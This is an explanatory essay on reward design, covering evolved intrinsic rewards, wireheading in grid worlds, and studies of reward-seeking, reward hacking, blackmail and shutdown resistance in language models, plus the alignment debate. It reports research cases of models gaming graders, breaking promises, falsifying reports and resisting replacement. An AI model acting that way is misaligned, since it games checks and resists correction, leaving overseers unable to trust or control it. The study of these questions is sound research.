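### Inner rewards for capture the flag

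Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues applied the idea to a much harder problem in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018). Two teams of two play a five-minute video game, and the team that carries home more of the other side's flags wins. Each player takes 4,500 actions per game, so a reward for winning gives very little guidance, and agents with only that reward learned nothing.

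The researchers trained 30 agents together and gave each one its own reward weights for 13 events, such as picking up a flag or being tagged by an opponent. From time to time, the training program compared two agents. If one looked too weak, it copied the other's policy, reward weights and learning settings, and each copied weight had a 5% chance of changing by 20%. Training lasted about 450,000 games.

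On maps new to both sides, a pair of the resulting agents captured on average 16 more flags per game than a pair of experienced human players. Some of this skill came from improvements other than the evolved rewards. In a version of the game without opponents, agents from a similar population collected 14 flags per match when they learned from the game's standard points and 23 when they learned from evolved rewards. A neural network that worked at two speeds raised the figure to 37.

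Early in training, agents put a large weight on picking up the opponents' flag. Later that weight fell, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for losing a flag doubled. This fits Kanagawa and Doya's suspicion that beginners and experts benefit from different rewards.

People still supplied much of the reward function. Jaderberg and colleagues chose which events started with positive weights and which with negative ones. A 20% change can never reverse a sign, so the search could change the size of the penalty for being tagged but could not turn it into a reward. The agents also inherited learned skills along with their rewards, whereas a child does not inherit its parents' knowledge of where to find food.

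### Selfish and shared motives

*Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) used evolution to search for rewards that lead agents to cooperate. In the Cleanup game, five agents collect apples worth 1 point each. The apples grow only if an agent leaves the field to clean up waste, which earns no points. In the Harvest game, apples grow back more slowly where few are left, and they never grow back in a patch that the agents have stripped bare.

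Groups without evolved motives scored a total of about 0 points in Cleanup and 400 in Harvest. Wang and colleagues then added an inner reward based on how much each of the five players had recently collected, and used evolution to determine how the reward depended on those amounts.

In one version, each agent had its own inner reward, selected for that agent's own score, and played with random partners. These groups did no better in Cleanup and only moderately better in Harvest. The inner rewards had mostly evolved to be selfish. In another version, all five players in a game shared one inner reward, which was selected for the group's total score. These groups did as well as groups with a hand-written dislike of inequality. In Cleanup, the evolved reward in effect rewarded agents when others received reward.

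Individual selection could also produce cooperation, but only if the program grouped cooperative agents together. Every agent in these experiments knew exactly how much the others had received, which real animals and people rarely know.

### Rewards learned over many lifetimes

In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019) used meta-gradients to adjust a reward function so that agents trained with it would earn more total task reward over a simulated lifetime. The reward function was a neural network that took in everything that had happened to the agent so far. Each lifetime began with a random policy, and only the reward function carried over from one lifetime to the next.

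In one world, the agent had to find an invisible goal in a set of rooms. The goal stayed in the same place throughout the agent's lifetime of 200 attempts. The learned reward function first rewarded the agent for going to places it had not visited. Once the agent had found the goal, the function rewarded it for returning there instead. Standard curiosity bonuses kept encouraging the agent to explore even after it had found the goal.

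Unlike the reward functions in the earlier simulations, this network built its own measure of novelty from the agent's history. This is better evidence that an outer criterion can produce curiosity. However, the criterion was task reward rather than survival, and the researchers had designed a world where exploring would help.

Another world contained three objects whose values changed from one lifetime to the next. Object A was worth between −1 and 1, B between −0.5 and 0, and C between 0 and 0.5. The learned reward function led agents to try A and C, stick with the better one and avoid B. In a version where A and C swapped values every 250 attempts, the learned reward turned negative a few attempts before the swap. This weakened the agents' preference for their current object, so they adapted faster.

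Zheng and colleagues also tested whether the learned rewards worked for different agents. They reversed the controls, added diagonal moves and switched to another learning algorithm, and the rewards remained useful each time. Methods that passed on a policy instead of a reward performed badly with reversed controls, although one of them did better than the learned reward when nothing had changed. This suggests why selection would use drives instead of inherited instructions, a question the economic models left open. If bodies vary, a liking for figs will still be useful to a child whose arms are longer than its parents', but an exact sequence of muscle movements may not be.

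Unlike an animal drive such as a liking for sweetness, the learned reward function kept a record of the places the agent had visited. It therefore did some of the learning that an animal would do with the rest of its brain, which limits the comparison between the two.

### Language models as reward designers

Ma and colleagues built Eureka, a system that uses the language model GPT-4 to write reward functions for robot tasks. GPT-4 received a description of the task and the simulator's source code and wrote 16 reward functions, and a learner trained on each. GPT-4 then received the best one, with a summary of how each part of the reward had changed during training, and wrote 16 more. Five independent runs of five rounds each produced 400 candidates per task.

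Eureka's rewards matched or beat those written by experts on 24 of 29 tasks. The learner's settings were tuned for the experts' rewards, so the comparison did not obviously favour Eureka. When GPT-4 saw only the overall score, without the summary of the reward's parts, the average result on one group of nine tasks fell by 28.6%. Some of the best rewards were negatively correlated with the human ones.

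Eureka could also start from a reward function written by a person, and it improved every one the researchers tried. Ma and colleagues suggest that people are good at identifying which facts about a situation matter but less good at turning them into a reward function.

Research in 2026 has concentrated on making the search more efficient. Li, Tan and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Scripted Search*, note that evaluating one candidate can take hours in robotics, so a full search takes hundreds of hours. They examined a method that explores a tree of possible revisions and found that 77% of its 684 candidates neither improved on the best reward so far nor informed a later proposal. Their own system lets a language model consult the complete record of past trials, including the failures. With the same number of candidates, its success on ten two-handed manipulation tasks was 29.9% higher than the average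 of other methods, and its score for managing a power grid was 192.8% higher. The average is easier to beat than the best of those methods.

Other projects vary the loop. *R^2E* (2026) argues that earlier systems can hinder the search by using the language model in a single undifferentiated role. *EvoNav* (2026) evolves rewards for robots that move among people, starting from a simple hand-written reward with a bonus for arriving and a penalty for collisions. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same kind of search to the agent's learning rule.

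Eureka and the system of Li and colleagues select a reward separately for each task, and the reported results measure how well agents do on that same task. An animal's drives have to work in places its ancestors never saw, so a test closer to evolution would try the selected reward on a task that wasn't used in the search.

### Four needs and twelve numbers

Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, ran this test, in small grid worlds with keys and doors. Each candidate reward had four needs, which four events could relieve: seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping something, and opening or closing a door or box. Every need $h_k$ started at 0.5 and stayed between 0 and 1. At each step it grew by a refill rate $g_k$, and it fell by an amount $s_k$ if the event occurred. The reward was

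$$r = V_{\text{before}} - V_{\text{after}}, \qquad V = \sum_k w_k h_k^2$$

where the weight $w_k$ could be positive or negative. This is a form of homeostatic reward, but with needs for events instead of food or warmth. Three numbers for each of the four needs make twelve, and the search set all of them. The agent learned from this reward and the task reward together.

Metoyer compared two ways of searching for reward functions. An evolutionary method called CMA-ES drew candidates from a bell-shaped distribution and moved the distribution towards those that scored well. The other method drew candidates at random. Each method tried 120 candidates, and Metoyer trained six agents with each candidate, three on each of two tasks, for a total of 1,440 training runs. Metoyer then did 20 more runs for each of the three best candidates from each method, bringing the total for this stage to 1,560,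 and kept the best reward function from each method.

A run's score was the agent's average success rate over the whole of training, also called the area under its learning curve. This measure favours fast learning, since an agent that failed throughout the first half of training and succeeded every time in the second would score 0.5.

With so many candidates and tasks, a researcher could easily search the results for whichever comparison looked best. Metoyer therefore published the code, the rule for choosing the winners and all the planned statistical tests on 28 October 2026, before the search began.

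The winning reward function from the evolutionary method gave all four events positive weights, and only its need for new views refilled. The weight for picking something up was 0.632, and one pickup emptied that need. The first pickup in an episode therefore gave a reward of $0.632 \times 0.5^2$, or about 0.16, and later pickups gave none. The first drop gave about 0.24, and the first use of a door gave about 0.10.

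### The unseen task

In the unseen task, the agent must open a side room, take the key inside and unlock another door to reach its target. Metoyer trained 20 new agents with each reward on this task and the two tasks from the search. The comparison also included a hand-designed reward with three needs from Metoyer's earlier paper, *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026).

| Reward added to the task reward | Unseen task | Door and key (in the search) | Unlock and pick up (in the search) |
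|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.004 | 0.286 | 0.003 |
| Novelty bonus | 0.064 | 0.603 | 0.006 |
| Winner of the random search | 0.298 | 0.867 | 0.294 |
| Winner of the evolutionary search | 0.457 | 0.837 | 0.349 |
| Hand-designed, three needs | 0.768 | 0.903 | 0.073 |

On the unseen task, the evolved reward clearly beat the task reward alone, the novelty bonus and the winner of the random search, as predicted in the published plan. All three differences are very unlikely to be due to chance. But a score of 0.457 is far from mastery, and by the end only 4 of the 20 agents succeeded at least 90% of the time.

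All 20 agents with the hand-designed reward reached that level. On this task, its rewards for handling objects and doors were limited to picking up a key and opening the door that was locked at the start. Metoyer suggests that agents may have received the evolved reward for opening the side room, leaving none for opening the locked door. This explanation is untested, and the hand-designed reward also differed in having a door need that refilled. On the unlock-and-pick-up task, where the hand-designed reward covered picking up objects and opening doors in general, it scored only 0.073. This pattern fits Ma and colleagues' suggestion that people's main contribution is knowing which facts matter.

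The evolutionary method had no demonstrable advantage over random search on the tasks used for selection. Its best candidate scored 0.707 during the search but 0.587 on fresh runs. Some decline is normal because the highest of many noisy scores is usually partly luck, but that does not explain why the three best random candidates all improved on fresh runs. Metoyer suggests that random search did well because only four choices mattered much: giving positive weights to pickups and to doors, and not refilling either of those two needs. A random candidate has about one chance in 16 of getting all four right, so seven or eight of 120 candidates should do so.

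The evidence for transfer therefore comes from a single unseen task, in small grid worlds, with one learning algorithm and one set of settings. Researchers have tested searches for learning rules more widely. Metoyer cites a 2025 Nature paper by Oh and colleagues, who discovered a rule that outperformed several established algorithms on benchmarks not used to find it.

### A free way to satisfy every need

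Metoyer next tested whether the evolved reward would still work when agents had a shortcut that had not existed during the search. These grid worlds have an action called "done", which normally does nothing. Metoyer trained 20 new agents on the door-and-key task with this action unchanged, and 20 more in a version where it set all four needs to zero. The agents without the reset scored 0.829 and all 20 learned the task, while those with it scored 0.136 and only 4 learned it.

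The formula shows why pressing the reset paid. When every need is zero, $V$ is zero, so a press pays the whole of $V_{\text{before}}$. At the start of an episode this is

$$0.5^2 \times (0.554 + 0.632 + 0.966 + 0.406) \approx 0.64$$

An agent could therefore collect in one step the reward it would otherwise have got by looking around, picking up the key, dropping it and opening the door. The press also removed the guidance that had made the reward useful, because the needs for pickups, drops and doors never refilled, so the key and the door gave no reward for the rest of the episode.

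Pressing repeatedly could not keep raising an agent's total reward, because the agent lost as much reward while its need for new views grew as it regained from a later press. No policy could collect more than about 0.64 from the needs in one episode, with or without the reset. Reaching the goal in 20 steps gave a task reward of about 0.97. An agent that pressed once and then solved the task would have earned about 1.6 in total, compared with at most 0.64 for an agent that never solved it.

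Solving the task still earned far more reward than ignoring it, but the agents failed to learn this. Their behaviour stayed close to random. Near the end of training they chose the reset on 7.9% of steps, less than the 14.3% expected from choosing evenly among seven actions, so they were not pressing it compulsively. They scored lower than agents given only the task reward, which scored 0.286, but Metoyer had not planned a formal test of that difference.

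In the earlier paper, Metoyer found the same failure with the hand-designed reward. Only 2 of 80 agents learned the door-and-key task with a penalty-free reset, compared with 71 of 80 without one. A penalty of 0.1 for each press of the reset restored learning in every run. Researchers call this form of reward hacking wireheading, because the agent triggers its reward signal directly instead of doing what the signal was meant to encourage.

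The test of the evolved reward covered only one task and one reward found by search, so it cannot show how often such failures would happen elsewhere. But it does show that selecting a reward by search does not guarantee that the reward is safe against shortcuts.

### What a search can select against

The reset did not exist during the search, so the search could not score candidate reward functions on how agents would respond to it. Metoyer recommends adding to the search the exploits that a designer can foresee and tasks that differ more in structure.

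The formula allows a safer reward. If the four weights added up to zero, a press at the start would earn no reward, while the first pickup still could. Some other event, such as seeing a new view, would then have to be penalized, and Metoyer did not test whether agents would learn well under such a reward. A search that included the reset could have favored it.

Adding environments also adds training runs. With ten tasks instead of two, Metoyer's search would have needed 7,200 runs instead of 1,440. That would be affordable in these grid worlds, where the whole search stage cost about 22 US dollars in computing. It would be much harder in robotics, where each run can take hours.

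Natural selection had an advantage here, because the ancestral world contained dangers and temptations without anyone having to think of them in advance. But it could not select against things that did not exist yet, which is why the child in the sweet shop has so little protection. A designer's search also leaves out future shortcuts, as well as any present ones that the designer overlooks.

### Who sets the outer criterion

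A designer who uses search to find a reward function still has to choose $F$, the measure used to compare candidates. This is often easier than writing a reward by hand, because a reward has to guide an untrained agent step by step, while $F$ only has to measure the result. In capture the flag, winning was useless as a reward but worked well as the criterion for choosing rewards.

The search will also exploit anything that $F$ leaves out. In one of Ma and colleagues' experiments, Eureka designed a reward for a simulated human figure that had to run, but $F$ did not measure whether people would find the figure's gait acceptable. The researchers then ran the search again with a person describing what was wrong with each gait. The second runner was somewhat slower, but its gait was safer and more stable, and a large majority of 20 people preferred it.

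The choice of $F$ matters even more when several agents interact. Wang and colleagues' agents became selfish when they were selected by how many apples each one collected, and cooperative when they were selected by the group's total. The researchers chose these selection criteria but didn't write either motive by hand.

People can judge candidates themselves, as they did for the running figure, but this is slower and more expensive than having a program score them. Kanagawa and Doya needed no score because births and deaths in their simulation determined which rewards spread. With this method, the designer has no say in which rewards spread, and in their simulation a liking for poison was among those that did.

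## What reward training leaves inside language models

An AI system normally stops receiving rewards when training ends, whether a designer wrote its reward function or a search found it. An animal keeps its reward function for life, so the child in the village still enjoys figs after learning where they grow. A language model gets its rewards from a grader, an automated process outside the model that scores its answers. The released model keeps the behaviour those scores produced but usually receives no more scores. What has the model internalised from its training?

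### An aim, a habit or the pursuit of reward

Suppose a company wants its model to write code in whatever way each user prefers. During training, users always want comments in the code and the grader gives commented code higher scores, so the model learns to add comments. It may have learned the intended aim of pleasing the user, a habit of adding comments, or reward-seeking, which means choosing actions because they are expected to be rewarded or graded well. All of these produce the same code in training. They come apart only when the user and the grader want different things:

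| What the model learned | User wants comments, grader rewards code without them | User wants no comments, grader rewards code with them |
|---|---|---|
| Intended aim | Adds comments | Leaves them out |
| Habit | Adds comments | Adds comments |
| Reward-seeking | Leaves them out | Adds comments |

A habit strengthened by reward can operate without any concept of reward. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, quotes the example of a system that grabs trash whenever trash appears near the centre of its view.

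Reward-seeking also differs from reward hacking, which is a behavior rather than a motive. A model can hack out of habit, for instance by always skipping difficult tests, while a reward-seeking model can behave perfectly as long as its grader rewards the right things.

### Teaching a model what its grader likes

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) ran a test much like the one in the table. Reading a model's written reasoning would have been easier but less reliable. On tasks designed to bring out reward-seeking, two saved copies of OpenAI's o3 model wrote about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39–42%.

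Telling the model in the prompt what the grader prefers doesn't work well either, because a capable model may recognise a test and do what it thinks the testers want. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the models' beliefs, meaning the information they act on, by training them further on invented documents. About 4,600 documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers, supported each belief. The documents described what the grader or someone else preferred but never how AI models behaved, so the models had no behaviour to imitate.

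The preferences concerned coding style choices with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks. In early experiments, the researchers taught one preference at a time, which failed. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from the documents that EU law favored a certain style, reasoned that the leadership must support EU law, and adopted that style.

The final method sets two preferences against each other. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers double quotes and users prefer single quotes, and another copy learns the reverse. The measure is

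$$\text{gap} = R(\text{grader: double, users: single}) - R(\text{grader: single, users: double})$$

where $R$ is how often the model uses double quotes. Reward-seeking makes the gap positive, the intended aim makes it negative, and a fixed habit makes it zero. For averages over several styles, Højmark and colleagues convert the rates to log-odds, because a rate that is already near 0% or 100% has little room to move.

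Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, each trained to please either the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified all three correctly. But on the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please users seemed to favour the grader slightly. The researchers attribute this to incomplete training, because the original model already favoured the grader and the new version had at least moved towards users. If they are right, the method is still more reliable for comparing two models than for classifying one.

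### What further training did to o3

The main experiment used four copies of o3, saved at successive stages of a single reinforcement learning run. The run was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training, so these copies differ from the o3 that the public used.

On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later copies sided more with the grader, whether the documents set it against users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. When the documents set two of those opponents against each other instead, the gap changed comparatively little, so later copies had not simply become more responsive to documents about anyone's preferences. The shift toward the grader was clear on short programming tasks but mixed on some longer ones.

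Højmark and colleagues then replaced quotation marks with honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, and then choose between keeping the promise and completing the work. The figures show how often it broke the promise:

| Copy of o3 | Taught that the grader rewards finishing the task and leadership wants honesty | Taught the reverse | Difference |
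|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The two conditions together show that the late copy's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded. The 9% alone would have made it look fairly honest. Results were similar in a second task that tempted the model to falsify reports. The individual rates are harder to interpret than the differences between them, because both sets of documents made the early copy break its promise much less often than before. The researchers suspect that reading so much about honesty had this effect regardless of what the documents said the grader rewarded.

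They also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained in a way that led them to cheat on coding tests. When the models chose between two ways of building a list, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 percentage points for the ordinary gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the cheating version. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose from 2 points to 15. A narrow habit of cheating would not make a model change how it builds lists to suit the grader, and the documents never mentioned the cheats. At least in gpt-oss-120b, then, training that rewarded cheating seems to have taught something closer to reward-seeking.

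### What the belief test cannot show

The test does not show why a model follows its grader. The model might seek approval for its own sake, as the child wants the taste of figs. Or it might seek approval as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification, just as the blue gate matters only because of what lies beyond it. The difference would matter if the grader lost its power over the model, because a model that sought approval only as a means would no longer have a reason to please the grader.

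A negative result is also hard to interpret. Højmark and colleagues revised their documents many times before the method worked reliably, and models sometimes failed to use what they had learned from the documents. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo's training may not have produced reward-seeking, or the documents may have worked less well on Olmo.

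The evidence that reward-seeking grew during training comes from one run, mostly on short tasks. This and the Olmo result support the claim that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking, but not that it always does. The method may stop working if future models notice that their beliefs were implanted.

### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for quantifying which training pressures make a trait, such as a tendency to cheat, more or less common. The researchers tested it across different training set-ups and models. *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more varied training is one such pressure, making reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

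A simple model, taken from neither source, shows how this could happen. Let $p$ be the share of attempts in which a model shows some trait. After a small training step, $p$ changes by roughly

$$\Delta p = \eta \, p(1-p)\,(R_{\text{with}} - R_{\text{without}})$$

where $R_{\text{with}}$ and $R_{\text{without}}$ are the average rewards of attempts with and without the trait, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The trait spreads if attempts that include it score better. It cannot spread if it never appears, because $p$ is then zero. Biologists use an equation of the same form for the spread of a gene, with fitness in place of reward, though researchers dispute how far training resembles evolution.

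Suppose the model can succeed in each environment either through a habit that works only there or by working out what the grader rewards. At first, the model is 1,000 times as likely to use the habit. It chooses each approach with a probability proportional to that approach's weight, and each round of training multiplies the weight of every approach that would succeed in that round by 1.1.

After 100 rounds in one environment, both weights have grown by the same factor, so the habit is still 1,000 times as likely as working out what the grader rewards. If the 100 rounds are split evenly among ten environments, each environment's habit gets ten rounds and its weight grows by a factor of 2.6. Working out what the grader rewards succeeds in all 100 rounds, so its weight grows by a factor of about 13,800, making it about five times as likely as any one environment's habit.

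The same arithmetic would also favour the intended aim if the grader rewarded it in every round. Reward-seeking gains an advantage over the intended aim only where the grader makes mistakes. If the grader rewarded something the designers did not want in 5 of the 100 rounds, reward-seeking would gain on the intended aim by a factor of $1.1^5$, or about 1.6. Varied training therefore removes narrow habits, but whether it favours reward-seeking or the intended aim depends on how accurate the grader is.

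*Physics of RL* reaches its hypothesis with a different toy model, in which reward-seeking can start out very unlikely and still dominate by the end if the training is varied enough. The relationship is approximately a power law, so each tenfold drop in the starting probability multiplies the variety needed by about the same factor. Højmark and colleagues did not vary the diversity of o3's training, so their results are consistent with this hypothesis but do not test it.

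### Misconduct that spreads

In Anthropic's 2025 study *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues found that models which learned to cheat on coding tasks also began to misbehave in unrelated ways, including sabotage. Højmark and colleagues interpret such results as a sign that the models had learned to treat the grader's approval as a target separate from doing the task.

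One partial remedy is to tell the model during training that the cheating is allowed, which reduces the conflict between what the designers say they want and what the grader rewards. The model still cheats in the same way, so if this instruction limits the spread to other behaviour, the model must be learning more than a set of actions. Later work found that unwanted behaviour can still remain.

### Teaching reasons

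Good behaviour can also spread, though less reliably. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied older versions of Anthropic's model Claude in fictional scenarios where misconduct, such as blackmail, would help the model achieve its assigned goal or avoid being shut down. The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several sets of examples and measured its average rate of misconduct across three such tests.

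| Training examples | Amount of text | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Refusing to misbehave in similar scenarios | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with more reasoning about ethics and values | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advising users about the users' own ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The advice examples resemble the test least, because the model in them is not under threat and has no action to take. Yet training on them matched the best result with about 1/28 as much text. It also produced the best overall score on a broader audit of misbehaviour, whereas training on scenarios like the test had not reduced misconduct on separate audits. The two methods could have seemed equally effective to someone who looked only at the original test.

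The quality of the advice mattered a lot. As the last step in preparing the examples, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's account of how Claude should act and why. Without this step, the misconduct rate was 19%.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. In one experiment, this training reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. But the models still answered somewhat differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they think themselves, so they had not fully adopted the character.

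These gains came mostly from training on text, not from reward. OpenAI tested reward more directly by adding a small amount of reinforcement learning on realistic conversations in fields such as health, law and education. The training rewarded honesty, openness to correction and concern for human welfare. The resulting model outperformed a comparison model on over 80% of more than 50 separate tests of good behaviour. Reward can therefore affect more than the specific behaviour it reinforces.

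In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) report that two models with identical fine-tuning can end up with different values if they are first trained on different documents about how they should behave. This resembles the example of the comments, where one set of rewarded answers fits several aims. The earlier documents may determine which aim the model learns.

Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic acknowledge that their audits cannot yet rule out situations in which Claude would choose to take catastrophic action on its own. They also do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning reward hacking in environments that encourage it.

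### Do language models want to survive?

In some of the fictional scenarios, the model reads that its operators plan to shut it down or replace it, and some models respond with serious misconduct. In an animal, this behavior would suggest a drive to survive, but in language models it has at least two other explanations.

One explanation is that the model is imitating human writing. Language models first learn from an enormous amount of it, including many stories about machines that fight for their existence. Kutasov and colleagues think that Claude treated the scenario as the opening of such a story and continued it. Claude's safety training at the time consisted mostly of ordinary conversations, without the software tools available in the scenarios, so Claude may not have recognised that the same standards applied.

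New fiction about well-behaved AIs reduced blackmail, which supports this explanation. An experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the scenario called the AI something other than Claude also supports it, but the scenario was about sabotaging research, so it is only indirect evidence about survival. Both results show that expectations learned from text matter, but they don't rule out other causes.

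The other explanation is that staying on is a means to finishing a task. If completing a job brings a reward of 1 and being switched off halfway brings 0, any agent that pursues the reward has a reason to stay on, whatever the job is. In one transcript, a model assigned the goal of serving American interests reasoned that being decommissioned "would permanently end that capability". Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) report a related finding in *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs*. But a model's written reasoning is not always a reliable guide to why it acts, and a rebellious machine in a story would probably give the same reason.

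The two explanations can both be true. The model may have learned from human writing that an agent with an important goal resists being stopped, and the scenario then gives the model a goal.

A model with a drive to survive for its own sake should try to stay in operation even when it has no task, when another system would finish the task equally well, or when shutting down would help it achieve its goal. It should also do so under any name. The scenarios with strong assigned goals cannot test this, because in them staying in operation also serves the task. The simulated agents that sought variety posed a similar problem, since an agent that eats to keep exploring looks much like one that eats to live.

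It is also less clear how such a drive would arise. In Kanagawa and Doya's simulations, agents that died early left fewer children, so deaths directly shaped which rewards evolved. A language model's grader scores its answers, and switching the model off afterwards does not lower the score. Rewards for long tasks could still favour staying in operation until the work is done. If that tendency persisted after the work was done, staying in operation would have changed from a means into a drive, much as people still like sweet food when they have plenty to eat.

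Kutasov and colleagues found that misconduct fell during further reinforcement learning, even in a model without the extra documents, and they took this as evidence that reward training had not caused it. But that training rewarded harmless behaviour, so it is a weak test of what rewards for finishing long tasks would do. The evidence so far fits imitation and unfinished tasks better than a separate drive to survive. A stronger test would compare one model before and after training on long tasks, in a scenario where its replacement is certain to complete the work.

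## The dispute over building drives into AI

Sexual desire helped our ancestors leave offspring. People still have the desire, but many now use contraception. Researchers in AI safety disagree about whether machines that learn from reward will likewise pursue something other than what their designers selected for.

### The argument from contraception

Evan Hubinger and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization*, used natural selection as an example of an outer search that can produce minds with aims of their own. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, made a stronger version of the argument in *AGI Ruin* (2022). It has three premises and a conclusion:

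1. Selection judged our ancestors by one criterion, fitness.
2. It produced people who do not pursue fitness for its own sake, as contraception shows.
3. Training an AI resembles selection, because an outer process keeps whatever scores well on a criterion.
4. So designers cannot rely on a trained AI to aim at the criterion they trained it on, especially in new circumstances.

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, who also work on AI alignment, reject the comparison between training and selection. Their own argument goes like this:

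1. Selection changed genes, which specify how a brain learns and what it finds rewarding. It did not adjust what any adult had learned.
2. Training adjusts the AI's mind directly, in many small steps, much as experience adjusts a brain.
3. So learning within one life is a closer parallel to training than selection is.
4. So contraception tells us little about how far a trained AI's aims will depart from its reward.

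Both sides accept that people use contraception and that selection favoured fitness. They disagree about whether AI training is more like natural selection or like learning within a lifetime. The amount of feedback is one reason to side with Pope and Turner, who favour the comparison with learning. If a brain adjusts itself once per waking second, it makes about a billion adjustments in 50 years. The same life provides only one result for selection, and that result cannot change the person who lived it.

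Contraception is not a malfunction from the individual's point of view, because a person's reward function rewards sex whether or not it leads to a child. In Rayo and Robson's model, even optimal selection would produce people who want things other than fitness.

But people do not simply pursue their own rewards either. Many avoid an addictive drug because they know they would enjoy it, and some alcoholics take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant. Turner accepts that human values depart from human reward and points out that this has happened billions of times. He concludes that designers should stop treating a reward as a statement of what they want. For example, a trainer teaching a dog to stand on its hind legs may first give it a treat for lifting its front paws, which matters to the trainer only as a step towards standing.

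This answers the claim that a gap between reward and aim must be a failure, but a designer can't use it to predict which aims a given reward will produce. Turner agrees that nobody knows how to make a superintelligent system reliably learn values compatible with ours.

Pope and Turner's argument is also weaker against the idea of evolving rewards for AI, because the comparison with evolution fits this method better than it fits ordinary training. A designer who searches through reward functions and trains a new agent on each one is running two nested searches, as in nature, and the outer search changes only the reward function. The agents may then keep pursuing their rewards where this no longer brings success, much as people do when they use contraception.

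### Rewards taken from the world

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) make one of the most ambitious proposals for giving AI better rewards. They want AI systems to learn over months or years from the consequences of their own actions. At present, they argue, human experts often grade an AI's answer before anyone has seen its results. They would prefer rewards based on those results. For a cake recipe, the reward could come from a report by someone who has eaten the cake.

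In their sketch, the reward function is a neural network that takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the world. It might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken for a user who wants to get fitter, or use exam results for one who wants to learn Spanish. The user's reports of how satisfied they are adjust how the network combines these signals. This design has the same two levels as the optimal reward equation, with user feedback in place of the equation's fitness measure.

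The best argument for this design is that people could correct a bad reward while the agent was still learning. Silver and Sutton discuss the well-known example of an AI that is told to make as many paperclips as possible and turns the whole world into them. They argue that, with their design, signs of human concern would change the reward long before that happened. They add that this does not guarantee good behaviour, and that people have fewer chances to intervene when agents act alone for long periods.

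Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies how the brain's reward system might apply to AI, replied the same month in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. An AI rewarded for steps on a fitness tracker could attach the tracker to a paint shaker. One rewarded for the user's sleep could drug the user, and one rewarded for the user's approval could threaten the user. Byrnes doubts that a system that uses feedback to choose among many reward functions would help much, because a capable AI could exploit every one of them.

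Byrnes also doubts that correction will keep working indefinitely. When an agent misbehaves today, its designers switch it off, change the reward and try again. He expects this to remain effective and profitable for quite a while, but to fail once an AI plans well enough to anticipate its designers' intervention and work around it, just as someone who expects the cafeteria to be closed packs a lunch.

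One reader objected that reward hacking might hold back AI progress too. If AIs doing research learned to write papers that only looked good, their work would stop producing advances, and companies would have to solve the problem before going further. Byrnes replied with the example of an owner who asks an AI to earn a billion dollars and presses a reward button only once the money is in the bank and has passed every check. Until the AI can seize the button, this reward is hard to fake, so reward hacking need not hold back progress on such tasks. The button would be much less effective for safety research, because experts disagree about which safety arguments are right and a convincing wrong answer could earn the reward.

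### Built-in costs

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, proposed a less flexible design in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). His agent calculates its discomfort, or "intrinsic cost", in a module that learning cannot change. A separate part learns to predict future costs, and the agent plans its actions to keep them low. Designers could make the cost low when the agent has a charged battery, encounters new situations, is in contact with people or sees joy in people nearby.

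The main advantage of a fixed cost is stability, since neither a persuasive user nor the agent's own experience can gradually change it. But any mistakes in it are also permanent unless a designer corrects them. A cost that depends on joy needs some way of detecting joy, and the agent might find that forced smiles or recordings of laughter trigger the detector. The agent's learned forecasts are another weak point, because they guide its plans. If it wrongly forecasts that copying itself to another computer will lower its costs, the fixed module can register the error only after the copy exists.

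### Machines with something to lose

In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio (2019) suggest building robots from soft materials full of sensors, so that a robot could detect damage and depletion throughout its body. The robot would have to keep itself within safe limits, as an animal does, and its internal signals would work somewhat like feelings.

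They argue that a machine with nothing at stake has no basis of its own for deciding what matters. A vulnerable machine could judge a new situation by how the situation affected its own condition. They propose linking such a machine's feelings to those of others so that it treats them well.

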